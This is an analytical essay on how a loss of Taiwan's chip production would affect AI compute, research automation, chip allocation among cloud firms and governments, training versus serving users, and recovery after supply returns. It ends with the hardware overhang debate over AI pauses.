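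More AI labor may also add little to progress without better AI. The research organization METR, whose results Cunningham and colleagues cite, had agents look for ways to train a small language model faster. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly leveled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The returns to human labor fell much more slowly. The agents' result comes from a single run, but it suggests that a developer might gain little by taking chips from experiments or customers to run more copies of the same system.

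While deliveries continue, a developer can give new chips to AI systems doing research. If deliveries stopped, it would have to take those chips from other uses. OpenAI's 100-fold increase was possible only because coding by AI had used less than 1% of its research compute six months earlier. OpenAI could not repeat an increase of that size if the share is now above 1%.

More efficient software would ease this competition. The price of running a model at a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, though part of that came from better chips. Developers could run the same number of AI researchers on fewer chips each year, or more of them on the same chips. Even so, in Anthropic's scenario of full self-improvement, compute is the only limit on the pace of progress, according to The Decoder. A halt in Taiwan's chip production would keep that limit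 from rising.

### Before, during and after automation

The freeze model shows how much faster research would have to become. The table assumes two years without new chips, β and λ of 1, and a constant speedup from AI researchers.

| Speed of research compared with human-led research | Quality of algorithms after two years | Months behind the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 times | 17 |
| 2 | 6 times | 14 |
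| 5 | 13.5 times | 10 |
| 10 | 26 times | 6 |
| 30 | 76 times | 0 |

Research would have to run about 30 times as fast to fully make up for the missing chips. That is nearly the maximum speedup possible if the elasticity is 0.83, and far above the maximum of 6 times if it is 0.71.

If Taiwan's output stopped in late 2026, AI systems doing AI research would probably be adding less than a twofold speedup, so AI would still be 14 to 17 months behind after two years. More capable systems would shorten the delay if they arrived during the halt, but the halt would probably delay them too, because more capable models have so far depended on growing training compute.

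A loss midway through automation is harder to judge, because the speedup depends heavily on the share of tasks that still need humans. In the model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, unlimited AI labor could make research at most about twice as productive if AI can do a quarter of the tasks. The limit is about 6 times at half of the tasks, 35 times at three-quarters and 370 times at nine-tenths. On these numbers, the effect of a halt would change most between half and three-quarters automation, unless experiments limited research more tightly. Anthropic's 26% counts the work AI does rather than the tasks it could do, so it is not quite the same measure.

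Once AI can do nearly all of the research, humans no longer limit the speedup, and the outcome depends mostly on how much experiments limit it. If the conditions for a software intelligence explosion had already been met, a halt would not prevent one, because those conditions assume a fixed number of chips. If experiments capped the speedup at 6 times, AI progress would still be about nine months behind the old trend after two years.

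The old trend is also a low standard if AI systems are doing the research, because without the loss the same systems would have had more chips and made more progress. Two years after the loss, algorithmic progress at its present rate would take about 18 months to make up for the missing training compute. At ten times that rate, it would take less than two months, but a better model might not be ready that soon because frontier training runs can take three months or more.

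## Which firms and governments would get the scarce chips

If chip deliveries stopped, a developer's computing power would depend on whether it could keep or increase its share of the existing chips. A few cloud companies own most of those chips, and some of the leading AI developers rent from them.

### Owners and tenants

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Google held about 5 million H100 equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of those were in its own TPUs.

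OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. xAI was the exception among independent developers, since it owned most of its compute even before SpaceX acquired it.

A laboratory inside a large company doesn't automatically get that company's chips. Google divides its compute among Google DeepMind (its AI laboratory), other internal uses such as search and advertising, and cloud customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) notes that a large portion is therefore unavailable to DeepMind.

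### Contracts and their emergency clauses

Rental contracts for chips that are already running would stay in force if deliveries halted. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that AI developers dominate the market for four- and five-year contracts, which often cover 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's newest GPUs at a time. Smaller companies mostly rent for one to three years, or on demand. Most of the world's AI chips are less than two years old, so a five-year contract that began when the chip was new would usually have at least three years left. The large developers could therefore keep most of their rented compute through a two-year halt, while a start-up with a one-year contract would have to renew within months, on terms set by the chips' owner.

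Commercial contracts often contain a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when an event outside its control, such as a war, prevents it from doing what it promised. The wording of the big cloud contracts is mostly confidential. A cloud company could probably use such a clause to avoid supplying chips that never arrived, but probably not to take back working machines. The clause would hurt developers whose plans relied on data centers under construction. In April 2026, customers had already booked all the capacity due to open until August or September, according to SemiAnalysis.

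Cloud companies that also develop models would face a conflict of interest when contracts expired. Google could give DeepMind the TPUs it now rents to Anthropic, but it would lose a high rent and damage a company in which it has invested. Oracle and CoreWeave have no leading models, so OpenAI has less reason to fear that they would keep the chips for themselves. In some deals, a large cloud company rents chips from a smaller one and passes them on to an AI developer. If the developer failed to pay during a recession, the large company would still have the chips.

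### What the 2025–26 shortage shows

The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour, according to SemiAnalysis. Chips were even harder to get than that increase suggests. On-demand capacity had sold out, and customers who had some would not give it up. Half of the providers SemiAnalysis asked could not supply even 64 GPUs of the H100's generation. Some tenants sublet parts of their clusters, while AI developers kept old chips off the market by renewing their contracts. Already having chips seems to have mattered more than being willing to pay the most for them.

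Prices rose further during 2026, but the measures differ. For the H200, an H100 with more memory, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports a 143% increase since January and Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports 160%, although both use figures from the same data company, Ornn. For the H100, they report 54% and 35%, respectively. In Ornn's data, H100 prices also fell early in the year, while SemiAnalysis' contract price was rising. In mid-October, the H100 cost $2.74 an hour in transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

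Rental prices for the oldest GPUs fell despite scarcity. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that their median posted price fell from $1.77 to $1.06 an hour between October 2024 and November 2026, while the median for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45. Part of that rise may come from expensive new models entering the newest group. Still, customers with a choice evidently prefer new chips. If Taiwan's production halted, they would have less choice every month, and the price of old chips would probably rise too.

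The last unsold chips would matter for a few weeks. Four or five customers have provided about half of Nvidia's data center revenue, according to Epoch AI, and they would presumably get its finished GPUs first. Estimates of how long stocks would last differ because they cover different buyers. Bloomberg Economics (2026) expects chip inventories across the economy to run out within weeks. A confidential 2022 study, reported by Mickle in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, found that many of the biggest American technology companies could operate for several months.

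### Government priority

The US government's main tool would be the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the president put defense orders ahead of all others, require companies to accept contracts, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defense (Rozenshtein 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*).

Federal agencies routinely issue priority orders, millions of them, and each supplier has to pass the priority on to its own suppliers, according to the law firm Baker Donelson. The government already uses these orders for software and IT services, so the armed forces could probably use them to get cloud computing ahead of other customers without raising new legal questions. They could also claim wafers from American fabs for weapons. The armed forces might still leave most of the compute for others. If the five largest owners have kept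 their 71% share of a stock of 40 million H100e, an order for one million H100e would take about 3.5% of what they own.

Moving chips from one AI developer to another would require the allocation power, which is much less tested. The government used it to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the Covid pandemic. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court cited by Rozenshtein, found that presidents had otherwise barely used it since the 1950s. The Act also forbids general control of a civilian market unless the president finds that the material is scarce and essential to national defense. The president could easily make that finding after a loss of Taiwan. The Act would shield a cloud company from damages if it broke a commercial contract to obey an order.

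The US government seems never to have used the Act to allocate AI chips or cloud capacity. The Biden administration used the Act's separate information-gathering powers to make AI companies report on their training runs. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply its Claude models on the Pentagon's terms, but that dispute was about conditions of use rather than who should get the hardware.

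Outright requisition would be harder because Congress let the Act's original power to seize property lapse in 1953. A compelled contract, for which the government pays, could achieve much the same result, as could a voluntary one. In June 2026 President Trump invoked the Act to let weapons makers and the government plan munitions production together, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Cloud companies could similarly agree on which data centers should serve the armed forces or a national AI project.

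It is unclear whether the compulsory powers are still in force, because Congress extended the Defense Production Act only to September 30, 2026. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the administration was still directing money under the Act in late October, but that doesn't establish whether the compulsory powers remain in force. If they have lapsed, Congress would have good reason to restore them in a war. The Act's wording would probably not stop a president who wanted to direct AI compute. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that administrations of both parties have kept widening what counts as national defense.

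Export bans would decide where new chips could go. The United States already restricts sales of AI chips to China, and Taiwan plans to make unauthorized shipments of AI servers and advanced chips there a crime, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*. If Taiwan's factories were lost, the US government could extend its restrictions to friendly countries and keep chips made in Arizona at home. South Korea could respond by withholding its memory chips. Export bans would have less effect on chips already abroad. American cloud companies have built many data centers in other countries, and the governments there could claim capacity in them, just as the US government could in data centers at home.

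### The economic shock

Governments and companies would be making these choices during a severe recession. The main estimates of lost output in the first year are:

| Estimate | Blockade | War or cutoff of Taiwan's chips | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | World −5.3%, US −3.2%, China −8.9% | World −9.6% ($10.6 trillion), US −6.6%, China −11% | Chip shortages by industry, plus trade and financial shocks |
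| Semiconductor Industry Association, 2022 | — | US −11% ($2.5 trillion), China −16% ($2.8 trillion) | Cutoff of Taiwan's chips; calculation confidential |
| Institute for Economics and Peace | World −2.8% ($2.7 trillion), China −7% | World −$10 trillion | No published detail alongside the figures |

Bloomberg Economics calculates that losing Taiwan would remove 62% of the world's capacity to make cutting-edge logic chips and 31% of its capacity to make less advanced ones. It assumes that industries lose output in proportion to their missing chips, and follows the effects to their suppliers. Under these assumptions, a blockade cuts production of advanced electronics by 60%. The war scenario adds wrecked shipping routes, an end to US–China trade and a Chinese ban on chip exports. If every industry that needs chips stopped completely, the loss in a war would exceed 15% of world output.

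Bloomberg Economics' estimate of 62% is well below TSMC's roughly 90% share of leading-edge capacity, probably because Bloomberg counts a wider range of chips as cutting-edge. The estimate may be reasonable for the whole economy but understate the loss of AI chips.

A McKinsey study for the Semiconductor Industry Association estimates a larger American loss than Bloomberg Economics' war scenario does, even though it covers only the effects of losing Taiwan's chips. McKinsey may have assumed that a missing chip more often stops a whole production line, but outsiders can't check. The Institute for Economics and Peace expects a blockade to cost the world about half as much as Bloomberg Economics does, but it expects Taiwan's economy to shrink by nearly 40%, compared with Bloomberg's 12.5%. The two organizations therefore disagree about more than the severity of a blockade, so their similar totals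 for a war only weakly support each other.

None of these estimates measures how much money would remain for AI. Bloomberg Economics warns that a crash in AI stocks and a slump in AI investment could make the American loss worse than it modeled. American investment in data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The lack of chips to install would by itself stop much of that investment.

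A recession would also reduce demand for AI, but probably not by enough to make chips cheap. Suppose demand at a given price had been growing 2.5-fold a year, in line with supply. After one year without deliveries, supply would be at 40% of trend, so demand would have to fall 60% below trend to keep rents from rising. That is possible if much of the demand comes from start-ups spending investors' money, since that money could vanish in a crash. Demand from companies that use AI to save on wages seems less likely to fall that far. SemiAnalysis argues, largely from its own experience, that AI tools return many times what they cost. If so, users could pay much higher rents.

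A chip shortage would probably make some loans to AI companies safer and others riskier. Nebius, an AI cloud company, borrowed about $775 million in July 2026 against its installed GPUs and the payments its customers had promised, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). Lenders with that kind of security would probably be safer after a halt. A company that had borrowed to build a data center but was still waiting for chips would owe interest without earning anything, and might have to sell its building or its few chips to a richer competitor.

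Funding replacement fabs is a more serious worry than funding purchases of existing chips. The largest cloud companies would have cash, since they could no longer spend it on accelerators. Epoch AI estimated that their investment was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so a halt in accelerator purchases would relieve that strain unless their other businesses also collapsed. The chipmakers would be in a weaker financial position. Mickle reports that Intel's leaders told the incoming commerce secretary in early 2025 that its manufacturing business needed $50 billion to $70 billion. Samsung is based in South Korea, where Bloomberg Economics expects output to fall 23% in a war. Banks might not lend to either company until the fighting ended. Cloud companies or governments would then have to pay for the fabs in advance, which they have been slow to do in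 peacetime.

### Whether one developer could keep scaling

The leading developers have been increasing their compute faster than the world total, partly by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI expects this to become harder within a few years, as their share grows and total production sets the limit. In a halt, taking share would be almost the only way to grow. The time it buys is:

months of growth = 12 × ln(final share ÷ starting share) ÷ ln(yearly growth before the halt)

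The table applies this to a fixed world stock. The starting shares are illustrative. 25% is about what Google owns, and 71% is what the five largest owners hold together.

| Developer's share | Months of growth at 2.5-fold a year | At fourfold a year | What everyone else keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 25% | 21 | 14 | 79% of their compute |
| 10% to 25% | 12 | 8 | 83% |
| 10% to 71% | 26 | 17 | 32% |

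One developer could plausibly stay on its old path for about a year, with modest losses for everyone else. Staying on it for two years would usually require a merger of several large companies or a government order, and most other users would lose their chips.

Google is in the best position to do this without buying anything, because it already owns the chips and DeepMind already uses TPUs. But it would have to take the chips from paying customers and from its own products. OpenAI and Anthropic would need the consent of the cloud providers they rent from, or enough money to buy out other customers whose contracts had years left.

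The chips are also scattered. Epoch AI's database covers 44% of the world's AI compute across 86 sites, an average of about half a percent per site. A developer with a quarter of the world's compute would need about 50 sites of that size. It could run experiments and serve customers across them fairly easily, but a single training run is harder to split. The extra chips would therefore help research more than they would increase the size of the largest model.

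Control of the small remaining supply of new chips could matter almost as much as control of existing chips. If deliveries fell to 10% of their former rate, they would add about 9% to the world's stock in a year. Spread across all users, the new chips would add little to anyone's compute, but a developer that started with a tenth of the world's compute and got all of them would nearly double its own.

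## How developers would divide chips between training and serving users

A developer that could not get more chips could still move its existing ones from serving users to research, or the reverse. Even if they stopped serving users completely, OpenAI would gain only about six months of its usual growth in research compute, and Anthropic less than four months.

### Present use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025, counting research, training and inference together:

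| Developer | Compute used (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together the five used about 6 million H100e, or roughly 40 to 50% of the AI compute running at the time. The intervals for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how much of each company's compute goes to its AI lab. They know more about OpenAI, which disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity. Epoch AI converted this into H100e using the specifications of the Nvidia chips that OpenAI probably had.

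The estimate for OpenAI leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Epoch AI thinks including them would add about 25%, and at most 50%. OpenAI doesn't control these chips, so it could not simply switch them to training.

OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Most of the research compute in 2024 went to experiments, and about 10% went to final training runs. Final runs also took a minority of research compute spending at two much smaller Chinese developers, about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*).

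Anthropic spends a larger share of its compute spending on research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* uses the filing, published in October 2026 for a planned IPO, to estimate how the company divided its compute spending in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers took at most 27%, free use took up to 7%, and training, research and internal use took at least 66%.

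These shares limit how much research compute a developer could gain by no longer serving users. OpenAI could double its research compute, the equivalent of six months of growth at fourfold a year. Anthropic could increase its research compute by about half, or three to four months of growth at the same rate. Both estimates are rough, and Anthropic's shares measure spending rather than chips. Both companies would also lose nearly all their revenue.

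### How large a training run could get

Final training runs could grow by much more than total research compute, because they start from such a small share. Suppose OpenAI had used all of its 1.74 million H100e for a single 90-day run. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a well-run training job might reach 40% of that. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, so the run would have used:

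1.74 million × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 5 × 10^27 operations

Grok 4's training run is the largest of known size, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's chips could have supported a run roughly ten times as large. Developers keep the size of most of their recent runs secret, so a run larger than Grok 4's may already have taken place.

OpenAI could not actually use all its chips this way. The table shows how quickly the headroom shrinks:

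| Chips used for 90 days | Utilization | Size compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All of OpenAI's chips, 1.74 million H100e | 40% | 11 times |
| The half not serving users | 40% | 5 times |
| Half of those, leaving the rest for experiments | 40% | 2.7 times |
| One site with 250,000 H100e | 40% | 1.6 times |
| The same site | 25% | About the same |

The site in the last two rows is the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, which was the largest site that OpenAI had to itself at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's data. OpenAI shared one larger site, in Atlanta, with Microsoft. A training run can span several sites, but the chips then have to exchange data over much slower links than those inside a data center, which probably lowers utilization.

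The 40% may be too high. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% for the main stage of training at the Chinese companies, which use a version of the H100 with slower connections. But an H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so a developer that could train entirely in 8-bit might get up to twice as much computation from the same chips.

The headroom would be larger after a loss in late 2026, because data centers have grown. Epoch AI expected the Abilene data center to reach the equivalent of a million H100s by November. At 40% utilization, that site alone could complete a training run six times the size of Grok 4's in 90 days.

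### Why records could continue for about a year

If OpenAI still uses half of its compute for research and a tenth of that for final training runs, those runs take about 5% of its compute. To keep its largest runs growing fivefold a year on a fixed number of chips, OpenAI would have to raise that share to 25% after one year. If it took half of the increase from experiments and half from users, compute for experiments would fall by 22% and compute for serving users by 20%.

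A second year at the same pace would need 125% of OpenAI's chips. Even if OpenAI gave 40% of its chips to final training runs, the growth would last only about 15 months. It would last somewhat longer if OpenAI now spreads the 5% it uses for final runs over several models, because it could then combine those runs into one.

Developers could also train each model for longer. Normally, a developer that trains for a year risks finishing after a rival that started later on better chips. During a halt, rivals would have no better chips to wait for, though one might still start later with better algorithms and finish first.

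A series of record-size training runs would be poor evidence that a halt in Taiwan's chip production was doing no harm. Developers could be freeing chips for these runs by doing fewer experiments, which would slow algorithmic progress later. They might also struggle to serve the resulting models. A larger model needs more computing for every answer, so a developer short of inference chips would have reason to train a smaller model for longer instead.

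### Revenue or research

Developers earn far more from serving users than they spend on the computing for it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on serving paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware. During a halt in Taiwan's chip production, customers would bid against each other for the same capacity, so each chip a developer kept for research would cost it more in lost sales.

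Developers also need that revenue to pay for their chips. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, with about $70 billion due within a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Its contracts with Google and Amazon require minimum payments whether or not it uses the chips. Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

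Anthropic's customers can leave for better service or a better model, which gives it a reason to keep both serving them well and training. A worldwide shortage would weaken the reason to serve them well, because OpenAI and Google would also have little spare capacity for customers Anthropic turned away.

Competition between developers would push them to use chips for research rather than for serving users. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to automate AI research and that the company would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. A company that believes this will be reluctant to move chips from research to serving customers, however much those customers pay.

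Anthropic's behavior in the present shortage also supports this. The company says that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had. Yet serving them took at most 44% of its compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later. Part of the reason could be that Anthropic buys most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead and did not foresee how much demand would grow. More efficient models also reduced the cost of each answer. But Anthropic could have moved chips from research to serving customers, and it apparently chose not to move enough to meet demand.

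In the third quarter, when demand again exceeded supply, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing capacity at much higher prices than it pays under its long contracts. This suggests it valued its research chips at least as highly as the extra capacity. During a halt, any short-term capacity would have to come from someone else's existing chips.

Less is known about how OpenAI or Google would choose. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses that pay by use, while OpenAI has around a billion users, and many of them pay nothing. OpenAI could cut free service without losing much revenue at first, but free users might lose the habit and goodwill that would later lead them to pay.

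### Where training and serving overlap

Training and inference are less separate than the percentages make them look. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make the successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is inference and takes up much of the computing. Denain and Wu therefore assume a utilization of at most 20% for this stage, which reduces the headroom for training runs that rely heavily on it.

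Generating attempts for training is so similar to serving users that the same chips can do both. A developer could serve customers during the day and generate attempts at night. Anthropic manages its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and it already encourages customers to use Claude outside peak hours. Chips in scattered data centers would also be more useful for generating attempts than for the main stage of training, since separate attempts don't depend on each other.

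Longer reasoning also changes how developers would divide chips between training and serving. A model that writes out more intermediate steps often gives a better answer, so a developer without enough chips for a larger training run could improve results by using more compute on each question. But if each answer took ten times as much compute, the same chips could answer only a tenth as many questions. Developers would probably reserve long reasoning for customers who paid a lot and for their own researchers.

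AI developers' own researchers are also becoming large users of the models. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. This use is technically inference, but its purpose is research. Anthropic's figure of at least 66% for research also includes its internal use of Claude, so it overstates the share of computing that goes to training and experiments.

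### How much more the same chips could serve

A halt would end most of the recent growth in capacity to serve users. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that agentic inference capacity was growing 4.6-fold a year. More computing power accounts for a factor of 2.6, and the remaining factor of about 1.8 comes from newer chips having better memory and faster connections relative to their computing power. The 4.6-fold figure covers only hardware, so software improvements would add to this growth.

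Serving users depends on memory as well as arithmetic. A model first processes the whole input at once, which mostly requires arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory again for each token. Much of the chips' capacity for arithmetic is idle while they wait for memory.

Two software methods use this idle capacity. A server can process one user's input while it generates another user's answer. It can also use speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that speculative decoding raises total output 1.6- to 2-fold. But most major providers probably use it already, so they could not gain that much again during a halt.

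Better low-level software could still help somewhat. Epoch AI estimated that a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs running Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, could in theory produce about 640,000 tokens a second. It lowered the estimate to 400,000 after calibrating it against real tests. Closing the whole gap would raise output 1.6-fold, but developers would probably close only part of it.

| Source of extra capacity | Size | Without new chips |
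|---|---|---|
| More computing power | 2.6-fold in a year | Stops |
| Newer chips' memory and connections | About 1.8-fold in a year | Stops |
| Speculative decoding | 1.6- to 2-fold, once | Mostly used up |
| Better low-level software | At most 1.6-fold in Epoch AI's example | Continues for a while |
| More efficient models | Up to 1.7-fold from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 | Continues, but needs research compute |

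More efficient models are the most promising source of extra capacity. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5. If the whole reduction came from needing less computing, the same chips could do 1.7 times as many tasks, though newer chips may account for some of the reduction. Developers would have to train such models, so cutting research too far would eventually hurt users as well.

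Demand would very likely outgrow these gains. Epoch AI finds that the number of tokens AI companies process has been growing about tenfold a year. If software doubled the capacity of existing chips in a year and demand at current prices kept growing tenfold, the share of demand those chips could meet would fall to a fifth of what it was. The tenfold figure is an uncertain guide because nobody outside the companies knows how many of the tokens come from small, cheap models. A recession would also reduce demand.

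A chip shortage would limit long tasks the most. Epoch AI estimates that the Blackwell GPUs sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second when each request had 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million when it had 128,000. Coding agents often need inputs that long. Epoch AI expects a shortage to push everyday users toward smaller models and leave the largest ones for work valuable enough to justify the price.

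### What developers would cut first

In a six-month halt, developers would probably restrict free and low-priced use first and leave research mostly alone. Even if the gap in deliveries lasted eleven months, they could expect new chips before a major research project produced results, and falling behind a rival would hurt them more than losing some sales. This assumes that investors also expect the halt to be short. Developers would only have to stop adding capacity for paying customers, not take chips away from them, so the main effects would be higher prices and tighter usage limits.

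After a two-year loss, users would again bear most of the shortage in the first year. In the second, developers would face growing pressure to cut experiments, as final training runs took a larger share of the chips and customers offered more for the rest. This order depends on whether a developer has enough money to keep funding research. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in September 2026, enough to pay for over three years of computing at its third-quarter rate without any revenue, so it could keep favoring research through most of a two-year loss. A developer that relied on new investment could lose that funding in the recession and would then have to cut experiments much sooner, because they bring in no revenue for a year or more.

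If the loss were permanent, developers would probably cut large training runs first, once they had used up the year or so of growth available from existing chips. Each new model would stay competitive for longer if rivals couldn't train much larger ones, so developers could train less often and earn more from each model. Research would shift toward small experiments and making models cheaper to run, which would free chips for serving paying customers. The main exception would be a developer that believed automated research was close to speeding up its own progress, which might give up most of its customers to reach that point before its rivals if it had the cash or a government willing to pay.

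## What would happen when chip supply returns

If chip deliveries stopped for two years and then resumed where they left off, the world's AI computing power would stay two years behind its old path. To make up the lost time, factories would have to deliver more than before the halt, or raise their output faster.

### How deliveries could resume after a two-year halt

Let K be the installed base when deliveries stop, and m the rate at which they resume, as a multiple of the old rate. If deliveries then grow 2.5-fold a year, as before, the stock s years after the restart is:

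stock = K + m × K × (2.5^s − 1)

The delay is the time since the halt began, minus the time the old trend would have needed to reach the same stock:

delay = 2 + s − ln(stock ÷ K) ÷ ln 2.5

If m is 1, the delay is two years at every date. For any other m, the delay approaches 2 − ln(m) ÷ ln 2.5 years over time. The table leaves out chip failures and adds two cases in which the growth rate changes instead of the starting level.

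| How deliveries resume | Delay one year after the restart | Three years after | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old level, 2.5-fold growth | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| Half the old level, 2.5-fold growth | 29 | 32 | 33 |
| Old level, twofold growth | 25 | 30 | Grows 3 months a year |
| Twice the old level, 2.5-fold growth | 18 | 15 | 15 |
| Old level, 3.3-fold growth | 23 | 16 | Gone after 7.5 years |

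Halving the level at which deliveries resume lengthens the long-run delay by nine months, and doubling it shortens the delay by the same amount, because deliveries used to double every nine months. If growth returned to its old rate, deliveries would have to resume at more than six times their old level to eliminate the delay.

A realistic restart would include supply from factories built elsewhere during the halt. On the high path for replacement supply, those factories deliver 40% of the old rate after two years. If Taiwan then returned at full output, total deliveries would be about 140% of the old rate and the delay would settle at about 20 months, compared with 23 months on the low path. If Taiwan returned at only half its old output, the delay would be 25 months on the high path and 31 months on the low path.

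Doubling the old level would be hard but perhaps possible. It would take twice the packaging capacity and roughly a third of TSMC's leading-edge wafers, leaving fewer for phones and computers. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) attributes much of the growth since 2022 to factories switching from other chips to AI chips, and warns that the capacity left to switch is running out. It cites a forecast that AI will use 69% of the world's memory production capacity in 2027. A halt would leave some capacity still available to switch, so growth after the restart could be faster than it would have been at that date without the halt.

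Growth in compute might have slowed even without the loss of Taiwan's factories. The delay could then stay at two years while the gap in computing power narrowed. A two-year delay leaves 16% of the expected compute when compute grows 2.5-fold a year, but 44% when it grows 1.5-fold.

If Taiwan's factories were lost permanently, chip supply would return only as replacement supply slowly grew. Five years after the loss, the world would be about three and a half years behind where it would otherwise have been on the high path for replacement supply, and a little over four years behind on the low path. The delay would still be growing on both paths, because chip deliveries would not return to growing 2.5-fold a year.

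### What would accumulate and what would decay

Data centers waiting for chips would be the most visible backlog. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI, so builders could finish most sites already under construction before a two-year halt ended. Epoch AI lists three planned sites, Meta's Hyperion, QTS Cedar Rapids and Stargate UAE, that are together due to hold chips equivalent to 9.2 million H100s by January 2028, nearly a quarter of the estimated world stock in autumn 2026. It also reports that OpenAI expected its data center capacity to grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027.

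Some data center owners would stop building once they saw that no chips were coming. But a half-finished building and its grid connection keep most of their value, even if the first owner goes bankrupt and sells them. When supply returned, new chips could go into service within weeks of arriving, until the empty space ran out.

Chip designers would have two more years of designs ready. They could simulate these designs but not make test chips at TSMC, so some would probably fail when the first wafers came out. Memory makers could stockpile high-bandwidth memory for a while, but they would more likely switch their production lines to ordinary memory than keep stockpiling for two years.

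Money would accumulate less reliably during the shortage. The big cloud companies had been on course to spend more than their operating cash flow, so they would have had to borrow part of the money they didn't spend. Shareholders might ask for the rest to be returned to them.

Researchers would have a backlog of ideas they had tested only in small experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines how many past techniques researchers could still have discovered under a limit on computing, and concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. If that is right, researchers would find and use many improvements during the halt, and the backlog would consist mainly of methods that need very large runs.

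Meanwhile, much of what a restart needs would decay:

- **Staff.** TSMC's engineers would have had two years to take jobs at fabs abroad. The new fabs would gain from this, but Taiwan's would restart with fewer people who knew how to get high yields.
- **Suppliers.** Small Taiwanese makers of chemicals, package parts and server components could go bankrupt without orders, and fabs would need time to approve substitutes.
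- **Financing.** AI start-ups without chips would struggle to raise money, and lenders who had lost money on empty data centers would charge more for the next ones.
- **Confidence.** Customers might refuse to depend on Taiwan again and pay for a second source. But a company building a replacement fab would fear TSMC's return, much as Dow Chemical feared Sumitomo's in 1993, and might cancel the project as soon as a restart looked likely.

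Government support could prevent some of these losses. Engineers are probably the hardest to get back, since those who have moved their families abroad may not return when the fabs reopen.

### The hardware overhang argument

The idea that AI could jump ahead after an interruption comes from a debate about deliberate pauses. Opponents of a pause warn of a hardware overhang, a stock of computing power that developers could suddenly use when the pause ended.

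In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose argues that if governments paused AI training and then lifted the pause all at once, capability would rise so fast that researchers would have little time to notice and correct dangerous behavior. Most proposals for a pause leave out hardware research, since GPUs have many other uses, so hardware would keep improving. She assumes that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling every two and a half years, making it 16 times as large after ten years. Developers could use all of that improvement as soon as the pause ended. She thinks lifting the pause gradually would help only partly, because the hardware available for training would still improve faster than it would have without a pause.

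In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a related argument for developing AI sooner. He wrote in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* that short timelines were more likely to bring a slow takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang".

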